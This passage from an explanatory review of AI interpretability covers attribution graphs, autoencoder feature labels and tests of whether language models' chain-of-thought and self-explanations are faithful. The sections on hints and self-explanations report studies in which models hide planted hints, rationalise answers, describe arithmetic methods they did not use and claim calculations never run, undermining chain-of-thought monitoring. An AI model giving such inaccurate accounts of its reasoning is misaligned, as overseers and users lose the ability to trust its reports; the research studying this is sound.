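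This is good evidence for the Texas step, because the original model could have answered differently, which would have shown that the graph was wrong. Šekrst and Geld accept such tests as the best available standard, but note that the features they change still belong to the transcoder. The tests are also coarse, because researchers usually change whole groups of features by large amounts and report the range of layers where the effect is strongest.

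For the addition problem 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

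In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the measured effects of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

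A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still use a different mechanism than the original model, like the program that reaches the same scores as Ada's lender by deducting 20 points and sometimes restoring them. The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph doesn't show this.

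*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a related problem with another method of tracing computations. Two graphs could share as little as 37% of their combined connections and still produce equivalent outputs. The paper recommends extracting a graph at least three times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among these successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

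Freezing the attention patterns can leave the most important step out of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question on when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised by scrambling the letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

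By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be essential to an explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know what suppressed those features.

### A label is an explanation too

People rely on labels to interpret the graph, and each label is itself an approximate explanation of a feature. A person or a language model writes the label by looking at the texts in which the feature is most active and describing what they have in common. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this process and added a test in which a language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The label's score reflects how closely the predictions match the real activations.

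A wrong label can still predict a unit's activity well. Suppose a unit in a lender's network is active only for applicants who have both a late payment and a debt above 10. If 30 out of 100 test applicants have a late payment, and 27 of those have debts above 10, the label "late payment" correctly predicts the unit's activity for 97 applicants. The label is wrong for the three late payers with smaller debts, and would be much less accurate in a population with more of them. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI's researchers warned of the same problem with their own test, which cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that occurs alongside it.

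Ameisen and colleagues found they had made this mistake when they checked the addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one feature "sum ending in 5" because a 5 usually followed it in ordinary text, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9.

Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active for all twelve. A feature labelled "say 'during'" therefore covers only some of the contexts in which the model outputs that word. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features, so the concepts researchers find depend partly on the transcoder size they chose.

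### Turning a trained network's concepts into a new model

In March 2026, De Santis and colleagues published a way to turn an image classifier into a concept bottleneck model. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten pictures that activate it and ten that do not. They treat the name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures, and a new layer learns to predict those marks. A weighted sum of the layer's outputs gives the classification.

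The table shows accuracy when, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

| Pictures | Original network | New model | Best earlier concept model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday categories) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new model can help find errors. It misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But the step from picture to concepts is still opaque. Leakage also remains, since versions trained on random words do far better than chance.

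A hospital that adopted the new model would have an explanation of the model it uses, but accuracy was 3 to 7 percentage points lower in these tests. If the hospital kept the original network, the new model would be only a surrogate, and the accuracy figures do not measure how often the two agree on individual pictures.

### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used text instead of a list of features to describe activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. To keep the text readable, the researchers trained both copies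 on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the first copy for drifting from that style. These descriptions are separate from the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what happens inside it.

The method has already helped to find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

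Many details in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of the claims about specific details were. The same post describes an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which deliberately false summaries replaced the initial ones. After training, 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were implausible, yet the reconstructions captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may be enough for a good reconstruction.

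This supports Šekrst and Geld's main objection, that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They read the descriptions for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme and altered the model's activations to match. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

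### Random directions and practical tasks

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders find the true features when those features are already known. The test used artificial activations built from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

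They then compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the ordinary ones' 0.90 for the quality of their labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But the similar scores don't show that the ordinary features are meaningless either, because the restricted directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoders trained freely.

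Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers for detecting known properties in activations. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools may be enough once researchers have a hypothesis to test. They value their own method for suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, such as that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it starts writing the line. This is a fair defence of using the method to explore, but it is little help to an auditor who needs to rule something out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed it. In a November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current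 methods can deal with the critical failures that behavioural tests miss.

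## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Few people who use a language model will ever see an attribution graph. When they want to know why the model gave an answer, they ask it, and for most of them its reply is the only explanation they get. Such explanations come in three kinds:

- A self-explanation is a reason that the model gives after its answer.
- Written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, is a series of steps that the model writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it.
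- An introspective report is a statement about the model's internal state, such as which concept is active in it.

Suppose Ada's lender replaced its formula with a language model. "I refused her because of the late payment" would be a self-explanation. "40 minus 15 is 25, minus 20 for the late payment is 5" would be written reasoning if the model wrote it before deciding. "My representation of late payments is strongly active" would be an introspective report.

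### Why a convincing reason can be false

A language model explains its answer the same way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. No separate mechanism reads out the calculation behind the answer. When asked for a reason, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation, having learned what reasons look like from text that people wrote.

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model's attribution graph showed that it had used a different one, with separate paths for the rough size of the sum and its last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic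 "in its head" without such examples.

Written reasoning has a closer connection to the answer, because the model takes its own steps back in as input. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the steps serve as an external memory, and each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers. The extra passes can help even when the text is meaningless, and some models have solved complex problems after writing only dots. Models often run several computations in parallel. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 24 ÷ 3. A model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, while its text describes only long division.

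Claude's written reasoning can be accurate in some cases and made up in others. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that Claude had written down. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

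### Planting a hint

Researchers can test an explanation without looking inside the model if they know something that influenced the answer. The hint test creates such an influence:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
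4. The score is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin and co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As a hint, they always put the correct option in the same position in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, this pattern lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and co-authors tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so greater length doesn't indicate a more complete explanation.

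In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with the same six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them. Small differences between such scores mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

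Newer models still sometimes follow simple hints without mentioning them. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions they could usually answer. Dhoot measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. Every model showed the effect, with differences ranging from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5. Sixty questions is a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

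Asking language models directly about hints is of limited help. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports more than 9,000 tests on 11 models, which almost never mentioned hints unprompted but did so when asked. Instructions to report every hint also made the models report hints that did not exist and lowered their accuracy.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a bias in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" when asked in separate conversations, and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be a rationalisation.

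### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. For example, "Ada was refused because of her late payment" is true but leaves out her debt. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a large network.

They checked this on three small models with two other tests. One replaces the written reasoning with three dots, and the other makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step. Both measure whether the answer changes. With Llama-3.2-3B, some explanations had failed the hint test because they left out the hint. Of those that the unlearning method could examine, at least half contained a step that affected the answer.

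Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was about 90% with Gemma-3-4B but below 50% with the other two models. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, more attempts made almost no difference, which suggests that lack of space was not the only reason for those omissions. A user normally reads only one explanation, and the chance that it mentions the hint could be much lower than 90%. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time.

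### Changing one concept

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, studied influences already present in a question rather than artificial ones such as hints. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, just 30% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

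Their general method takes five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The researchers put each version to the tested model 50 times. The shift in its answers is the concept's real influence, which is zero if the answers stay the same.
4. The share of explanations that cite the concept is its stated influence.
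5. The correlation between real and stated influence is the faithfulness score, with 1 as the best possible result.

On 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These models are now old, and 30 questions are too few to rank them reliably. GPT-4o's 0.56, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86.

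Individual cases are more useful because they show what an explanation omits. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, citing ambiguity in its explanations. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, which made it no less ambiguous, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had contributed to its caution, probably because of safety training, but none of its explanations gave wealth as a reason. In a medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other concept. The model's explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less influence.

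The method has trouble separating the effects of related concepts. If a rewritten question changes a candidate's age but leaves in "thirty years of experience", the model's answer may shift because the question no longer makes sense rather than because of the age.

### Predicting altered cases

People often want an explanation so that they know what to expect next time. The simulation test measures this directly. A reader sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a score:

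gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means it did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader.

Suppose the language model at Ada's lender makes the same decisions as the old formula. The formula approves applicants who score at least 20, and it deducts 20 points for a late payment only if the debt is above 10. A reader who knows only that the model refused Ada might expect it to refuse similar applicants. The last three columns show what a reader would predict with no explanation and with each of two explanations.

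| Change to Ada's application | Model's decision (formula's score) | No explanation | "Late payment" | "Late payment with a debt above 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | approve (25) | refuse | approve | approve |
| Debt of 10 | approve (30) | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Income of 50 | refuse (15) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Debt of 20 | refuse (0) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

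The shorter explanation has a gain of 0.5 and the longer one a gain of 1. These gains depend on the choice of altered cases. Without the debt of 10 in the list, both explanations would have had a gain of 1.

Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases mostly from real records of patients, employees and bank customers, and allowed each to differ from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and used five other language models as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

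Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models, for example). They take this drop as evidence of self-knowledge. But models with no access to the internals of the model they were explaining still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of a self-explanation's value seems to come from being a sensible account of why a competent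 model would give that answer.

This experiment had no human readers, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with both human users and language models. Mayne and colleagues call the results of that test positive.

An explanation can get a good simulation score even if it misdescribes the model's mechanism. For example, someone who believed the false account that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would still correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58, because carrying the 1 and the model's actual method both give 94.

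### When the task needs the written steps

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that influenced the answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret a model. In one of their counterexamples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text.

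Other researchers reply that whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer depends on the task. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes Emmons and co-authors' distinction between reasoning as rationalisation and reasoning as computation. If a model can find the answer without writing anything, its text may only justify that answer, whereas a model that cannot has to do part of the computation in the text.

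*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reports a 2025 experiment in which the evaluation group METR gave models maths problems that they could not solve unaided, each with a clue to the answer. Some clues needed working out, such as "the number of characters in this Latin phrase plus 4,002". METR looked at 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written steps. Only three of these runs plausibly contained neither the model's main steps nor a mention of the clue.

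This is strong evidence, but METR's standard was fairly relaxed. By that standard, a model's explanation could claim that the sum 7 + 8 × 2 came from a dream and still count as faithful, because it showed the calculation. When METR required explanations to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made their explanations mention the clues more often.

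Dhoot found the same pattern without that prompt. The rate at which models used a hint without mentioning it was at most 5 percentage points above the baseline for hints that required a calculation, compared with up to 38 for simple hints. Part of the drop may have occurred because some models ignored the harder hints.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They put an error into one step of a correct chain of reasoning, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The final answer of Gemma-2-9B, a small model, then went wrong in 3.9% of cases on easy maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge, 40.9% on harder reasoning and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. When two people checked a random sample, they attributed fewer wrong answers on the harder reasoning tasks to the planted error (24% instead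 of 44%), but the order of the first three categories stayed the same.

On easy maths, the model usually reached the right answer regardless of what its text contained. But a model can also recover because it notices the error, and a small reasoning model in the same study followed far fewer of the planted errors. Jia and Mu also point out that their test can show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it reflects the computation inside the model.

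Barez and METR disagree mainly about how much an explanation has to include. For a long calculation, the model probably needed the written steps, and a reader can check them. But a language model could weigh three facts about Ada without writing anything, and an applicant's gender could also affect its judgement without being mentioned. Written reasoning is therefore least dependable for short judgements about people, who may have no other explanation to go on.

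### Reports on internal states

The school-method reply was a failed introspective report because it described a process that had not taken place. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the requirements for a successful one. The report must be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output, and it must recognise the state internally before putting it into words, rather than translating it directly. A model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" can do so by repeating a phrase it learned in training, without inspecting its internal state.

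To test the causal requirement, researchers find the pattern of activations that goes with a word, add it to the model's activations, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model in the prompt that half of the trials will have no injection. Without those trials, they couldn't distinguish a model that detects injections from one that always answers yes. Researchers also check whether the model names the right word.

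An injected concept might simply make the model more likely to write related words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by injecting the concept during the first part of a conversation and removing it before the question. The visible text is the same with or without the injection, so if the model does better than chance, the information must come from its hidden states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether the model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

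Developers can also train models to describe themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often cannot describe their internal features at first, but learn to with a small amount of extra training. The trained models also described their own features more accurately than other models trained to explain them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that this advantage is evidence of introspection. It argues that the advantage follows from the design of the comparison, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them.

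A model can make correct predictions about itself without observing its internal state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with particular words. Afterwards, the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question its training had never included. It had apparently learned to associate each prompt with a word, and the association carried over to questions about the prompt.

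For someone who wants an explanation, a report's accuracy matters more than whether it counts as introspection. Naming a planted word is much easier for a model than stating which details of an application led to a refusal. Training a model to do the harder task would require examples with correct answers. Researchers would have to get those answers from other methods, such as feature labels or attributions, and the model could learn those methods' errors too.

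## What makes an approximate explanation faithful and informative

People who receive an explanation can seldom check it against the model, so researchers have tried to define what makes an explanation good and to devise tests for it. An explanation can be faithful, plausible, stable or informative, and having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model behaves on other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

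| Explanation | Property it has | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada's score is 5 because the model gave her 5" | faithful | informative |
| An outline of a bird, drawn by an edge detector and presented as a heat map | plausible | faithful |
| The largest number on each application form (for Ada, her income of 40) | stable | informative |
| "The model diagnoses patients by their identification numbers", said of a model that really does | informative | plausible |

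The repeated prediction and the largest number are examples from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues. Most tests in the literature check only whether an explanation is faithful, so a statement that merely repeats the prediction always passes them.

### Deleting the important inputs

If a heat map marks the pixels a classifier relies on, blanking them out should reduce its accuracy more than blanking out others. This deletion test takes little compute, but the blanked pictures are unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and its accuracy may drop for that reason alone.

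In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures. They also tried the deletion test on invented data with 16 features, only four of them useful. Accuracy fell quickly even when a ranking put all the useless features first, so the worst possible ranking scored well on the test.

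Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), takes four steps:

1. The researcher computes a heat map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, the software replaces the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. The researcher trains five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. The researcher averages their accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the heat map, because it suggests that the missing pixels were informative.

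On three collections of photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values of the maps for noisy copies of a photograph, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps.

ROAR also has weaknesses. It tests new networks, which may rely on different pixels than the network the heat map is supposed to explain. If two regions of a picture carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can serve as clues. For example, a network could identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

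A heat map can also get a better ROAR score without containing any more information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test. This is probably because blurring makes the test remove connected areas instead of scattered dots. Song and colleagues also blanked out half of each bird photograph without using any information about the network. Retrained networks were right 28% of the time when the missing half was a randomly placed rectangle and 71% of the time when it was scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so those methods may score well partly because of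 the shape of what they remove.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map depends on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them. The network matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. A heat map that looks the same after such changes cannot help anyone debug the network.

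Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the parameters were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird stayed visible much longer. Someone judging by eye could mistake a randomized network's map for a genuine explanation.

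Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures may have caused the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a map of a random network may highlight the digit, and so should a correct map of a trained network. They built tasks in which the answer depended on only part of the picture. In one task, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task and both objects for networks without that training, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*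 (2022) also criticizes the version of the test that scrambles a network from the top layer down.

Showing that an explanation changes when someone scrambles the network's parameters proves little. A picture that displayed the parameters as coloured dots would also change completely, but it would not explain any prediction.

### Planting a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld knew which heat map was correct because they had designed the task so that a network could succeed only by looking at one of the objects. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same idea when they limited their models to ten words per prediction, and so did the researchers who planted hints for language models. This is the most direct way to test faithfulness, but it works only where researchers can control what the model relies on. An explanation method that passes such a test may still fail on a large model trained on ordinary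 data.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that, for ordinary data, comparing a heat map with what experts consider important can confirm the explanation only if the model itself relies on the right features. If the map misses a tumour that a doctor has outlined, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else.

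### When methods disagree

Since no test settles which method to trust, engineers often run several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanations. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the exact numbers, which are on different scales. Instead, they compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction.

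Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. Rank agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two methods put in the same position. If one method ranks debt first, income second and late payment third, and another swaps the last two, their rank agreement is 1/3, although they name the same three features.

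For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the units being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

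In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who said they encountered disagreements at work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but the results suggest that engineers often pick the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful.

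Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Gradients measure sensitivity and integrated gradients measure contributions, and they were one of the pairs of methods that consistently disagreed on tabular data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different methods agree about them more often, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because the methods can share the same error.

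Some instability in explanations comes from the models themselves. Suppose a lender's data include both debt and monthly repayments, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies on debt, and another an equally accurate model that relies on repayments. A faithful ranking of features by importance puts debt first for one model and repayments first for the other, so it can change when the lender retrains. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of such ties.

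### What attributions leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that even perfectly computed attributions can fail to answer the questions people most often use them for. Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that meets two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function.

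Suppose Ada's adviser wants to use an attribution to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise her score or lower it. Whatever rule he uses to read the attribution, the theorem states that

(chance he is right if the score rises) + (chance he is right if the score falls) ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model of that kind. He could reach a total of 1 by tossing a coin.

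In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that the adviser cannot tell apart. With a single feature, the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. They fix the model's behaviour near the person, then change its predictions further away until the average takes whatever value they need. A model that rises near the person and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. The construction requires a baseline that includes some inputs that are not near the person, and a type of model flexible enough to be adjusted this way, as ordinary neural networks are. Linear models are not flexible enough, and for them the attributions do give the right answer. A gradient also gives the right answer for any differentiable model, provided the change is small enough.

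Their alternative is to query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a model reacts to a watermark of 10 pixels. The check never raises a false alarm and catches a real reaction more than 90% of the time. This guarantee requires a known limit on the model's slope, because otherwise the model could react only to inputs that fall between the queried ones. One query is enough for a more specific question, such as whether a debt of 10 would get Ada the loan.

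### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues widened the question from attributions to other kinds of explanation. Their definition of an informative explanation has four parts:

1. The background class contains every function that the recipient thinks the model might be.
2. The prediction rules out some of these functions and leaves those that fit it.
3. The explanation may rule out more, and leaves the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation.
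4. The explanation is informative if this last step restricts what the model can do on other inputs. More exactly, if someone draws enough other inputs at random, there must be some chance that a function that fits the prediction gives them a set of outputs that no function fitting the explanation as well could give.

The explanation must rule out more than a function or two. A decision tree's output is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If Ada were told that the gradient was zero, she could rule out trees that split at exactly her income or debt, but she would learn nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

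Suppose Ada knows that the lender uses either its real formula or a simpler one with a flat deduction:

score = income − debt − 20 (the last term for any applicant with a late payment)

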